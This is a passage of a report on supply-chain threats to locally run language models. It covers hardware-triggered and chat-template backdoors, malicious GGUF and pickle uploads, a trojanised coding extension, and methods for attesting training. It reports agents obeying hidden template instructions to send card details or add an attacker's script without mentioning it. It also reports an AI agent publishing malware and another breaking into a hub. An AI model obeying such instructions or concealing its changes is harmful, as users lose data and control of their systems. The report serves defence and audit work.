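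Running the model in float32, a 32-bit format, was just as effective against the marker and barely changed the model's scores on general tests. But it is considerably slower and needs twice as much memory for the weights as a 16-bit format, which rules it out for many laptops. It may also do nothing against Weight2Shell, because float32 has the same smallest ordinary number as bfloat16, and a machine could still replace smaller numbers with zero.

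The main consequence for audits is that a hash identifies a file but not the calculation a machine performs with it. A signed copy of CertiK's altered model would pass verification on both computers. A company that approves a model on rented NVIDIA cards and then installs it on its employees' Macs has therefore tested something slightly different from what the employees use. Changing the runtime doesn't necessarily help, since Antipov reports that the difference persisted with two others, MLX-LM and vLLM. The runtime can even be the trigger, as in an attack cited by Loose and colleagues in which a model turns malicious once a compiler has optimised it to run faster.

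### Clean weights with a poisoned template

An attacker who edits the chat template doesn't have to train anything. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, left the weights of their GGUF models alone and added fewer than ten lines to the template, which the runtime applies every time the user sends a message. In simplified form, the new template 𝒯′ works like this:

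$$\mathcal{T}'(x) = \begin{cases} \pi + \mathcal{T}(x) & \text{if the user's latest message contains the trigger} \\ \mathcal{T}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here π is an instruction from the attacker, which the template places before the application's own instructions. The rule has the same form as a sleeper agent's, but it is written in plain text. Without the trigger, the model receives the same input as it would from a clean template. A tester who loads the developer's original files never runs the altered template.

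The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion weights. They compared a clean template with a poisoned one for each model, both with and without the trigger, on 500 factual questions. The trigger was an ordinary request for a precise answer, and the hidden instruction told the model to make subtle mistakes. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the poisoned template was used with the trigger, and barely changed otherwise. The wrong answers sounded reasonable. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a doctor instead of a priest.

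In another test, the models were given a hidden instruction to include the attacker's web link. A visible link appeared in 90% of triggered answers on average, and a link hidden in a comment appeared in 81%. The links never appeared without the trigger. Three of the models gave much the same results in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, another runtime. This is expected, because each runtime applies the template before the model runs.

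More capable models were often more vulnerable. With the trigger present, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights still answered 19.2% of the factual questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion answered only 0.2% correctly. Qwen3-4B was an exception, with 67.6% of its answers still correct. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions well also follow hidden ones well, though their evidence is only a correlation.

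Agents did more damage. One web-browsing agent reached a checkout page in four trials, and each time it sent the researchers' fake card details to their server, then completed the purchase as normal. A coding agent added the attacker's script to a web application after the developer made a common request, and didn't mention the script in its summary. Defences that look for malicious instructions in web pages or tool results had little effect, because the template puts its instruction where legitimate instructions normally appear. One defence reduced how often an agent obeyed the attacker from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks.

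*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that sort text into categories. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports poisoned templates in files that people had downloaded.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, which scanned them for known malware, unsafe pickle code and other dangerous files. The scanners raised no warning on the one model whose scan results the researchers show. Its template contained only standard commands, and none of the scanners evaluates the instructions in a template. Hugging Face decided in June 2025 that this was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio responded that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

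A hub could do much to address this with modest effort. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but they contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates. A small team could read them all and then check only new ones.

Users can protect themselves by comparing the template in their file with the one in the developer's repository. A line-by-line comparison shows an added block, even one disguised well enough to fool an automatic scanner. Companies often change templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. But a home user doesn't have to find out why the templates differ, because llama.cpp can load the developer's template from a separate file.

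### Testing the set-up that will actually run

According to Antipov, CertiK advises auditing a model in the environment where it will run and testing it again after any change of hardware, driver or runtime. That means testing the exact quantized file with the template, runtime and machine the user plans to use. A developer's published safety results are still useful for choosing a model, but neither those results nor the developer's signature applies to a file that somebody else converted.

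This testing is practical on one laptop. At 30 tokens a second, 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each take a little under three hours. Attacks as crude as the ones above can be detected with far fewer answers. In 50 coding tasks like those in *FloatDoor*, the malicious model would write about 25 vulnerable programs on its target card, compared with about six for the version without the malicious training. A change of a few percentage points would take hundreds of tasks to detect. The user also has to compare rates rather than individual answers, because different machines often word the same answer differently even when nobody has tampered with them.

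A company with three kinds of computer, two runtimes and two quantized builds has 12 combinations to test, and 1,000 answers from each would take about 33 hours of machine time at the same speed. Paying people to investigate the odd results would cost more than the machine time, and every driver update could mean repeating part of the work. The company could standardise on one combination and block automatic updates, but then it would miss security fixes for the runtime. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues proposed that hubs test how models behave after quantization, and wrote that the large platforms did no such testing. Everyone who downloads a file would then benefit from the same tests, although a hub can't test every user's hardware.

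Even a test on the right machine won't reveal a trigger phrase that nobody types, so it makes sense to read the template too. Most home users should check the template first, because this takes minutes and an attacker needs little skill to alter one. A short test of the 4-bit file on the user's own laptop would come next. Separate tests for each type of hardware matter mostly to organisations that approve a model on one kind of machine and run it on another.

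## Malicious model files and tampered tools found in the wild

Researchers built almost all the attacks described so far to study them, but criminals also attack people who download models. In the attacks that security companies have analyzed, criminals hid ordinary malware in or beside a model file, rewrote a chat template, or tampered with a tool. None of these attacks relied on anything the model had learned.

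It is much less clear how many users the attackers reached. The largest figure in circulation comes from Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face's library. According to The Next Web (2026), the company has scanned more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. But a scanner may flag a file merely because it calls an unusual function, which honest developers sometimes do too, so the flagged models deserve a closer look, and the figure doesn't show how many would harm anyone.

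### Files that run code when someone opens them

A pickle file can call functions as it loads. A legitimate model file calls one that rebuilds a block of weights, but an attacker can specify a function that runs a system command, and the loader will call it before the user types a prompt.

In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) describes an adapter on Hugging Face whose weight files, when opened in a controlled test, ran commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the adapter as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a malicious upload that posed as one of Alibaba's models in March 2026. It stayed up for at least three days before it was reported and removed.

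Hugging Face's pickle scanner, Picklescan, checks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that researchers at another company, Checkmarx, found functions that could run code but weren't on the list. ReversingLabs also found broken malicious pickles that Picklescan couldn't scan properly. A broken pickle can still do harm because the loader carries out instructions in order, so a malicious instruction near the start runs before the loader reaches the broken part and stops with an error.

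heise online's *Hugging Face* describes what seems to be the same case, in which the hub's checks didn't flag two malicious models. Two of the scanners found no problem, and Picklescan apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. The model the researchers examined looked like a test of the technique, so it may never have been meant for real victims.

Safetensors files prevent this attack because they contain no functions to call, but a full repository download may also include scripts and Python files, which attackers have used instead.

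### Copied pages and borrowed names

In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model card almost word for word. It included a script that downloaded and ran a Windows program for stealing data such as passwords. Downloading the repository did not infect a computer unless the user also ran the script.

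The Hacker News (2026) reported that the repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, but that someone was suspected of inflating both numbers to make it look trustworthy. If so, the download count is a weak measure of how many people the attack reached, and popularity is poor evidence of safety because an attacker can fake it within a day. Investigators later found six more repositories with a similar script.

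An attacker may also be able to register an account name that a genuine developer has abandoned. A program that fetches models by account and model name will then download the attacker's files. Hive Security lists this attack, called namespace hijacking, among five that target model repositories, though the evidence for it is weaker than for lookalikes. A user who had recorded the original file's hash would notice the change, but someone downloading the model for the first time would not.

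Attackers have also begun to automate the work. On November 24, 2026, an AI agent published a fake Llama model that contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises a JFrog investigation. The attack used the setting that lets a loading library run Python code supplied with a model. Within seconds of the upload, the program ran on the agent's own computer and exposed the agent's credentials, including a database password.

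The agent renamed its account and tried again about five hours later with a second fake model, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Although the agent was clumsy, an attacker who can produce new repositories every few hours can keep going even if most of them are removed.

### The Malspark scan

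Home users can learn little from this about GGUF, the format most of them use. On November 26, 2026, Düzgün, who writes for a security project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for tampered GGUF files. The scan found five malicious repositories, uploaded by two accounts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. All five offered "uncensored" or "abliterated" models.

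An account named Mir2k hid a Windows program at the end of two model files. The start of a GGUF file records where the weights end, and runtimes ignore anything after that point, so the model worked normally and the program stayed inactive. The chat template couldn't start the program either, because runtimes such as llama.cpp process templates in a restricted engine that can't access the operating system, so a template can only produce text.

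Mir2k got around this by relying on the user to start the hidden program. The altered template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. Pasting that command into PowerShell, a Windows program for typing commands, would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the program could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. It also targeted cryptocurrency wallets and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

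Mir2k uploaded the files on November 22 and 24 with clean templates and did not alter the templates until November 26. A user who read the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong. Hugging Face had disabled the repositories by November 28, so the complete attack was available for about two days. People who downloaded the files before November 26 have the hidden program but not the instruction that leads them to run it.

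The other account, timdedid, targeted agents. When a user's message contained a common English phrase, its template inserted a fake system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. An agent with permission to run commands could do this without the user pasting anything. However, the three repositories held identical copies of a model with only 1.7 billion weights, and in Fogel and colleagues' laboratory tests, less capable models were often worse at following hidden instructions. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

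The five models were downloaded 2,428 times. Düzgün's headline turns this into more than 2,400 victims, though the report itself points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to Mir2k's two models and 482 to timdedid's three. One person may have downloaded a file several times or never opened it. To be infected, a Mir2k user also had to have the later template and paste the command on a Windows computer. KIberblick notes that nobody knows how many computers were infected. For comparison, people and programs downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models an average of about 16 million times a day in the six months to August.

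These findings come from one author, who released gguf-radar, a free tool for detecting such files, at the same time and so has some interest in the threat looking serious. Others have confirmed parts of the report. KIberblick verified on November 29 that all five repositories were disabled. It also found a model in Ollama's public library with the same hash as one of the malicious files. That model was still available and had 173 downloads. Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled the repositories for breaching its content policy, but the company doesn't appear to have published its own account of the incident.

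Five is also a minimum, because the scan covered only what was online on a single day, two days after Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories that JFrog investigated. It looked for altered templates and hidden bytes, not for backdoors in the weights. The same is true of gguf-radar, which can rebuild a clean file but leaves the weights, and any backdoor in them, unchanged.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the malicious files, according to ThreatRoundup. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes an antivirus check of every file after each change to a repository, and since October 2025 the site has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that analyses suspicious files. But KIberblick reports that the malware check covers only files under 2 gigabytes. One of Mir2k's models had nine billion weights, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits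 each.

The safetensors loader rejects any file that contains more than the weights it declares, so Mir2k could not have hidden a program at the end of a safetensors file. GGUF runtimes could easily make the same check by comparing a file's length with what its header describes. The check wouldn't stop altered templates, and models in other formats also have templates, usually in a separate file.

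### Flaws and tampering in the tools

A GGUF file contains no instructions for the computer to execute, but a bug in the runtime can let a malicious file run code anyway. In 2025 the developers of llama.cpp fixed such a bug (CVE-2025-49847). A file with a crafted vocabulary could overwrite parts of the program's memory as it loaded, and might have been able to run an attacker's code. Bugs like this are a good reason to keep runtimes up to date, although they are not evidence of an attack, and criminals who can persuade people to paste in a command may not need a bug.

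In October 2026, an attack reached users through an official channel. Many developers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through an extension to their code editor. On October 29, an attacker replaced the copy of this extension in the marketplace run by Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to Fireworks, the hosting company whose breach also exposed Notion users' chats. Fireworks had exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding sessions, a few of which contained credentials that opened some of Cursor's internal tools. There the attacker found a credential for the servers that distribute extensions.

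The malicious version was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. It was the genuine extension with a short program added in front. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, this program collected details about the computer and tried to let the attacker log in remotely.

The remote login failed on most machines because turning it on requires administrator rights. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, found another mistake in the Mac version. The program checked whether remote login was off, received a permission error, and carried on as if it were already on. The program still left the attacker's key on the machine, so anyone who already had remote login on, or turned it on later, was exposed.

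People who received the file may not have been careless. The extension carried Anthropic's name and came from their editor's marketplace. Jenn Gile of OpenSourceMalware, quoted in The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026), warned that users with automatic updates could have received it without choosing to. Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions from another marketplace, Open VSX, which never had the malicious version. Comparing the two copies would have revealed the tampering, but few people would think to do that by hand.

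Claude Code normally uses Anthropic's hosted models, so most of those affected probably weren't running a model locally. But people install harnesses for local models through similar channels, and those harnesses often have the same access to the user's files. Someone who ran every model on their own laptop could still have received the malware by installing this extension on October 29.

Attackers also target the hubs that host models. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its production systems (Underhill, 2026, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*). An intruder who could alter files on a hub could replace a trusted developer's model with a malicious one under the developer's name. Signing model files protects against this as long as users check the signatures.

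### What these attacks needed from the user

| Attack | Where the harm was | What set it off | Effect of having no network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious adapter, May 2026 | Pickle weight files | Loading a file | Commands still run, but no data can leave |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | A script beside the model | Running the script | The script can't download the malware |
| Fake Llama model, November 2026 | Python code shipped with the model | Loading it with the trust setting on | The program can't send out stolen credentials |
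| Mir2k, November 2026 | A hidden program and the chat template | Pasting a command | The program starts but can't send out what it steals |
| timdedid, November 2026 | The chat template | A common phrase, if the agent may run commands | The agent can't download the script |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | The extension | Loading the extension in the editor | The attacker can't connect |

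All six attacks needed a network connection to achieve the attacker's goal. This supports the view that keeping a machine offline protects its user, but any of them could have worked against someone running a model on an ordinary connected laptop. An attacker who wanted to destroy files could have done so without a connection.

### Backdoors in the weights

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. News reports can suggest otherwise because they often call any hidden malware a "backdoor". The Next Web, for instance, writes that JFrog and ReversingLabs found hidden backdoors in models on Hugging Face, but the ReversingLabs cases were pickle files that ran code. Matsuoka stresses that such malware doesn't demonstrate a learned backdoor. The closest candidates are the weaknesses linked to politically sensitive topics that CrowdStrike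 and Hirundo reported in code from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder, but neither company showed that anyone had planted them.

Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to August 5, 2026, for a larger disaster, in which a trigger activates a dormant instruction in many agents and they destroy data that their owners can't recover. Matsuoka found public examples of the separate parts but none of the whole chain. To avoid overstating the danger, Matsuoka grades laboratory demonstrations, worrying behaviour in released products and confirmed attacks separately, and doesn't count several partial incidents as one complete attack.

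It is easy to read too much into this finding. A backdoor that stole one company's passwords would be serious even if it fell far short of Matsuoka's chain, and the paper is not meant to be an exhaustive survey. Matsuoka concludes that it would be equally wrong to dismiss the threat as too difficult or to treat experiments as evidence that a particular released model is malicious.

The lack of a confirmed case could mean that such backdoors are rare or that nobody can find them. Suppose N models in public use contain one, and each has a chance d of being discovered and reported. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of hearing nothing is

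$$P(\text{no public case}) = (1-d)^N$$

With invented numbers, if each of five backdoors had a 50% chance of discovery, the chance that all five would stay hidden would be only 3%. If the chance of discovery were 1%, even 100 backdoors would all stay hidden 37% of the time. How strongly a lack of discoveries suggests that there are no backdoors therefore depends mostly on the chance of discovery, d, which varies with what the backdoor does.

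A backdoor that made agents send passwords to an attacker's server would show up in network logs, which security companies routinely examine. If a popular model had one that was triggered often, somebody would probably have noticed by now. A backdoor that made a model write vulnerable code only for one named customer would be far harder to discover. Models with no known backdoor also write plenty of vulnerable code, so an investigator who found the flaw would have little reason to suspect the weights.

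Searching for such a backdoor is also much harder than searching for malware. ThreatRoundup reports that the Malspark scan analysed 572,184 chat templates without running any of them. Microsoft's backdoor scanner has to run each model many hundreds of times, and it may still miss triggers with no fixed wording. No one appears to have searched weights on a scale close to Malspark's.

The attackers' choices are better evidence that backdoors are rare, at least among criminals. Mir2k was distributing models to people who expected altered weights, and ProjectDiscovery had shown a month earlier that a working backdoor costs less than $50. Mir2k still chose to hide an ordinary program in the file and have the model prompt users to run it. Ordinary malware suits someone who wants passwords quickly, because it can steal them without waiting for a trigger.

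The same reasoning applies much less to governments or a developer's own staff. They can wait years, may care about only one target, and have reason to use a backdoor sparingly because each use risks exposing it. The public record is therefore decent evidence against common, crude backdoors in popular models, but very weak evidence against a few carefully targeted ones. For a typical home user, malware in a stranger's upload is currently a more likely danger than backdoored weights. That could change if hubs start checking every template and rejecting files with hidden programs, because attackers would then have more reason to tamper with the weights instead.

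## Whether anyone can show how a model was trained

A signature only shows who released a file, and no test is guaranteed to find everything someone hid in it. A trustworthy record of the training would let users check the data and code that produced the weights for tampering, instead of searching through billions of numbers. Software developers have kept similar records for years, but attackers have found ways around them.

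### Records of how software was built

Programmers write source code, and a build server turns it into the file that people install. Anyone who controls the server can add malware to the file while the source stays clean. Build attestation addresses this with a signed record of the source used, the process run and the file produced.

The best-known rules for these records are SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its *Build* track has four levels. Level 0 requires no record, and Level 1 requires one that may be easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record, which exposes tampering that happens after the build. Level 3 also covers tampering during the build, so the service must stop builds from influencing one another and keep its signing key away from the code it is building.

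A compromised build can still have a valid record. In May 2026 attackers ran their own code inside the release process of TanStack, which makes JavaScript packages, and used that process's identity to publish malicious versions of 42 packages. Their records correctly listed TanStack's repository and release process. SLSA (2026) explains that the records built into npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, reach only Level 2, although some reports said the packages had met Level 3. A Level 3 service would have blocked this particular attack.

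Reproducible builds let outsiders check a published file. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, calls a build reproducible if anyone who starts from the same declared source and tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Debian, Tails and NixOS, all versions of Linux, have put a lot of work into this. Volunteers build a package on their own machines and compare the result with the published file. An intruder on the original server can't reach the volunteers' machines, so a poisoned file won't match theirs. If the source is malicious, though, everyone will build the same malicious file.

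### Miasma

On June 1, 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish malicious versions of the company's JavaScript packages. The malware, called Miasma, ran as soon as somebody installed a package. It stole passwords and keys, then used them to infect other packages. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 packages and more than 90 malicious versions, and reported that they carried "authentic provenance signatures". Together the packages had about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Wiz's *Miasma* (2026).

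The attacker didn't need to steal a key for npm. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that npm lets a project publish automatically from GitHub. npm checks that the request comes from the right organisation and repository, and from a workflow (a file of build instructions) with the right name, but it doesn't check the branch (one of several parallel copies of the project's code). Red Hat protected its main branch, where changes needed a review, so the attacker created new branches, put a counterfeit workflow with the right name on each, published the packages, and deleted the branches, in some cases within seconds. Red Hat could have restricted publishing to a protected branch, but BoostSecurity infers from what happened that it hadn't.

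Each signed record accurately identified the throwaway branch. Anyone who required a release from the main branch would have rejected the packages, but the usual check is only for a valid record from the expected repository. Level 3 probably wouldn't have prevented this attack, because an isolated server would also have built the attacker's code. Rebuilding from the main branch should have exposed the attack, since Wiz found changes in the packages that did not match Red Hat's source.

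Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that the attacker used a compromised GitHub account. The packages are parts of Red Hat's web console, but Red Hat released no new version of the console during the attack, and its release process removes scripts that run at installation.

Miasma also created build records for the packages it infected as it spread. Microsoft calls those records forged, although the malware made them through Sigstore, the same signing service that model publishers can use. Over the next few days, the attackers added the malware to GitHub repositories, where it ran when a developer opened the repository in a coding tool such as Claude Code or VS Code. Build records didn't protect against this route, because the developer didn't have to install a package. On June 5, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories,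 according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

### What a record for weights would contain

A model's training data and code correspond to a program's source, and the training run corresponds to the build. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) say a record of the run should cover the datasets and how the developer sampled them, the training code, the software environment, settings such as random seeds, the type of processor, and the logs. It would also include the hash of the finished weights, which ties the record to one file. Model signatures don't yet routinely include this information. When OpenSSF (2025) released its signing format, it said it hoped to add training data sources and hardware.

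It is less clear who should sign the record. GitHub runs the build for a small software project and has little reason to lie about it. But a large AI developer often trains on machines it controls, so it would be vouching for itself. A user who distrusts Alibaba gains little from Alibaba's account of how it trained Qwen unless outsiders can check it.

### Why repeating a training run is hard

Most outsiders can't even try to repeat a training run, because they don't have the data. Some developers have legal reasons for withholding it. Hatta notes that training data can contain personal information or copyrighted work, and that a legal exception for copying web pages for analysis may not cover sharing them. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI therefore requires only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". That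 is a reasonable compromise for people who want to study or improve a model, but it doesn't help much against a backdoor, because a developer who had slipped in 250 poisoned documents would leave them out of the description.

A few developers release nearly everything. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, come with their training data and recipe as well as their weights. Marin and Pythia do too, according to *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). Someone with enough money could follow one of these recipes and get a similar, but not identical, model.

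Different processors add numbers in different orders and round differently, which is also why one file can behave differently on two machines. In training these differences accumulate, because each step starts from the result of the one before:

$$(\theta_{i+1},\, s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i,\, s_i,\, d_i)$$

Here θᵢ stands for the weights after i steps, dᵢ is the next batch of data, and sᵢ is the optimizer state, a running summary of recent changes that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. The function f is one step of training. A tiny difference in θ₁ affects every later step, so after tens of thousands of steps, two runs that follow the same procedure have different weights and their hashes don't match. The random numbers and the order of the data may also vary with the type of processor or the number of processors sharing the work.

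A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that anyone cheated, and a developer could train on a few undisclosed documents without the mismatch exposing them. Hatta points out that even the Linux Foundation's strictest openness tier, which requires all 17 listed components, doesn't guarantee that a rebuild will match. Someone who retrained OLMo could use their own copy instead of the original, but if the published data were poisoned, their copy would probably have the same backdoor.

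Developers can make training repeatable on their own machines by making the processors add numbers in a fixed order. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard in industry, although it can cut the speed of the backward pass of attention, part of calculating how to change the weights in each training step, by up to 37.9%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) says DeepSeek-V4's training system gives identical results from end to end. This would help DeepSeek investigate its own training, but outsiders would still need the data to repeat the training, and might need the same hardware.

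Hatta cites smaller-scale work by Chen and colleagues, who recorded the random choices made by the training software and replayed them during retraining. They exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one. For large language models, the cost of retraining is a further obstacle.

### A training run that outsiders can replay

Open-1B, released in September 2026, is an attempt to make every step of a language model's training checkable on other people's hardware. Its developer, Gensyn, published the weights, the data, the code and a copy of the model saved every 100 steps. Gensyn trained the model with its own library of mathematical operations, which always add numbers in the same order. The library calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on the processor. It also replaces the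 tiniest numbers with zero on every machine, because Apple's graphics chips already do so. CertiK's hardware backdoor relied on machines handling these tiny numbers differently.

To check a step, an auditor loads the saved weights and optimizer state, feeds in the same data and compares the result's hash with the published one:

$$H\big(f(\theta_i,\, s_i,\, d_i)\big) = h_{i+1}$$

If the starting point is right and all 80,957 steps pass, the final weights must have come from the declared data and code. Gensyn had to restart its own run several times from earlier saved copies, and compared the hashes of the repeated steps to confirm each restart was correct.

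The software runs on ordinary graphics cards and recent Macs, but checking everything would take one person far too long. Judging by the speeds that Donaghy and colleagues report, one data-centre card of the kind they used would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and nearly two and a half years for the whole run. Someone who picked a step halfway between two saved copies of the model would presumably have to replay about 50 others first. Gensyn wants many auditors to share the work. If together they checked a random 10% of the steps, a single doctored step would still have a 90% chance of going undetected. But all the materials are public, so anyone who became suspicious later could check the rest.

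Training this openly produced a worse model, one that few people would choose for their laptops. The reproducible operations made training about five times slower than a standard set-up on the same 48 cards. The run took about a month, which would cost roughly $100,000 if each card rented for $3 an hour. Open-1B was trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, and averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo.

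Open-1B is also only a base model. Anyone who fine-tuned it into a useful assistant would have to make the fine-tuning and the later quantization checkable too. The replay depends on a library that Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary, so a wary auditor would want to examine the library before relying on its results.

### Checking only some of the steps

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that takes much less computation. A program running alongside the training writes a signed entry for every step, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. The weights' fingerprint after one step must match the one before the next, which makes it hard to swap in different weights between steps. During training, the program also replays a random sample of about 1% of the steps to confirm that the declared data and training procedure produced the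 recorded result.

If the program checks each step with probability p, and k steps used undeclared data, the chance of catching at least one of them is

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each training step has a 1% chance of being checked, an attacker who cheats in 300 steps gets caught about 95% of the time. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system caught nearly every attack that used enough poison to matter, but they spread the poison evenly over the training run. An attacker could instead put all 250 poisoned documents into one step, since a typical step of Open-1B's training processed more than 1,000 stretches of text. A 1% check would miss that step 99% of the time. A backdoor learned in a single step might fade as training continued, but a developer who wanted to rule out this kind of attack would have to check far more steps.

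For a model with 2 billion weights, the extra work slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. These figures are favourable because the two graphics cards in that test sometimes had to wait for each other, and the program could do the extra work during those waits. Still, this is much closer to what a commercial developer might accept than a fivefold slowdown.

The method can also work when the developer keeps the training data private. Outsiders can ask whether a particular document was in the data without seeing the rest. Liu and Sharma designed this mainly to catch developers who train on test questions, but researchers who discovered a poisoned web page could presumably use the method to find out which models had been trained on that page.

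The main weakness is that the checking program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume the developer can't take it apart or imitate it, but they acknowledge that this is an engineering assumption. A determined developer with good engineers might be able to do either.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that assumption. It proves mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the data. But Liu and Sharma consider these proofs too slow for practical use. In one system they cite, proving a single training update took nearly a second for a network with 10 million weights, and models that run on laptops often have several hundred times as many.

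### Hardware attestation

Some recent processors can produce signed records themselves. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the owner starts a protected program, the chip encrypts the program's memory so that the owner can't read it. The chip also hashes the code as it loads, and engineers call this hash a measurement. To check the machine, a user sends it a random number, and the chip signs a reply:

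$$q = \mathrm{Sign}\big(k_{\text{chip}},\; (m,\, r,\, k_{\text{session}})\big)$$

Here m is the measurement, r is a random number from the user that prevents anyone from reusing an old reply, and k_session is a public key that the protected program has just created. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares m with the value they expect. If both checks pass, the user encrypts their data with k_session, and only the protected program can decrypt it.

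To record the training, the protected program would hash the data as it read them and the weights when it finished, and the chip would sign both hashes. Nobody would have to repeat the training to check the record, and the developer could keep the data secret. Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. But a large training run uses thousands of processors, and all of them need this protection, including the connections between them.

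Apple already uses the same technique for hosted models. Its devices send Private Cloud Compute requests only to servers whose measurements appear in a public log. A service like this gives people with modest laptops some of the privacy of running a model locally. The host's staff shouldn't be able to read the prompts, and if the program keeps no logs, the host has none to give to a court. But a measurement is only a hash, so it is useful to users only if outsiders can inspect the program's source and rebuild it to get the same hash, which requires reproducible builds. The technique also doesn't protect users against a backdoor in the weights.

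This kind of hosting slows a model only slightly. Phala, a company that sells it, measured a slowdown of less than about 7% for typical language-model requests on an NVIDIA H100 in 2024. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting data on the way to and from the graphics card.

Hardware attestations can be faked. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered signing keys from Intel processors and could then produce false attestations, including ones that made an unprotected NVIDIA card appear protected. The attacker has to open up the server, which rules out most strangers but not the host, who owns the server and is the party the user wanted protection from. A developer who trained on its own protected chips could fake attestations in the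 same way. Intel and AMD say that their protection isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. Hardware attestation is therefore a good defence against curious employees and intruders who break in over the network, and a weaker one against a host that is determined to cheat. Someone whose secrets are valuable enough to tempt a host to do this is better off with an offline machine.

### When the record is true and the data are poisoned

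Open-1B could pass an audit of every step of its training even if its data had been poisoned, since Gensyn would still have used the data it declared. Gensyn built the collection of 332 million documents by combining four public datasets, and relied mainly on the filtering that their creators had already done. If somebody had planted 250 poisoned documents on the web and they had passed those filters, they would make up fewer than one in a million of the total. A person who read a document every ten seconds without a break would need about a century to read the whole collection. Donaghy and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in arguing that an auditor can be certain which biases the model may contain.

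Even so, poison in text is much easier to look for than a backdoor in weights. If Microsoft's scanner flagged a possible trigger phrase, anyone with the data could search for it, count how often it appeared and read what followed. Without a suspected phrase, they could still look for clusters of strange documents. Anyone who found the poison could remove it and train a clean model, if they could afford to.

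A complete record also rules out editing the finished weights directly, as in BadSeek or Microsoft's Lazarus technique, because the published weights would no longer match the last step of training. The undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved possible need the same freedom to set the weights. An attacker who can only add training examples has to leave them in the record, where others may find them. The attacker could also tamper with the training code, but programmers know how to review code.

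For now this mostly benefits researchers. Hardly anyone runs Open-1B, and the record would also have to cover fine-tuning and quantization before it could protect someone running a 4-bit assistant on a laptop. Users of OLMo or Apertus get part of the benefit because anyone can search the published data, but they have to trust that the developers added nothing else.

### Software and models compared

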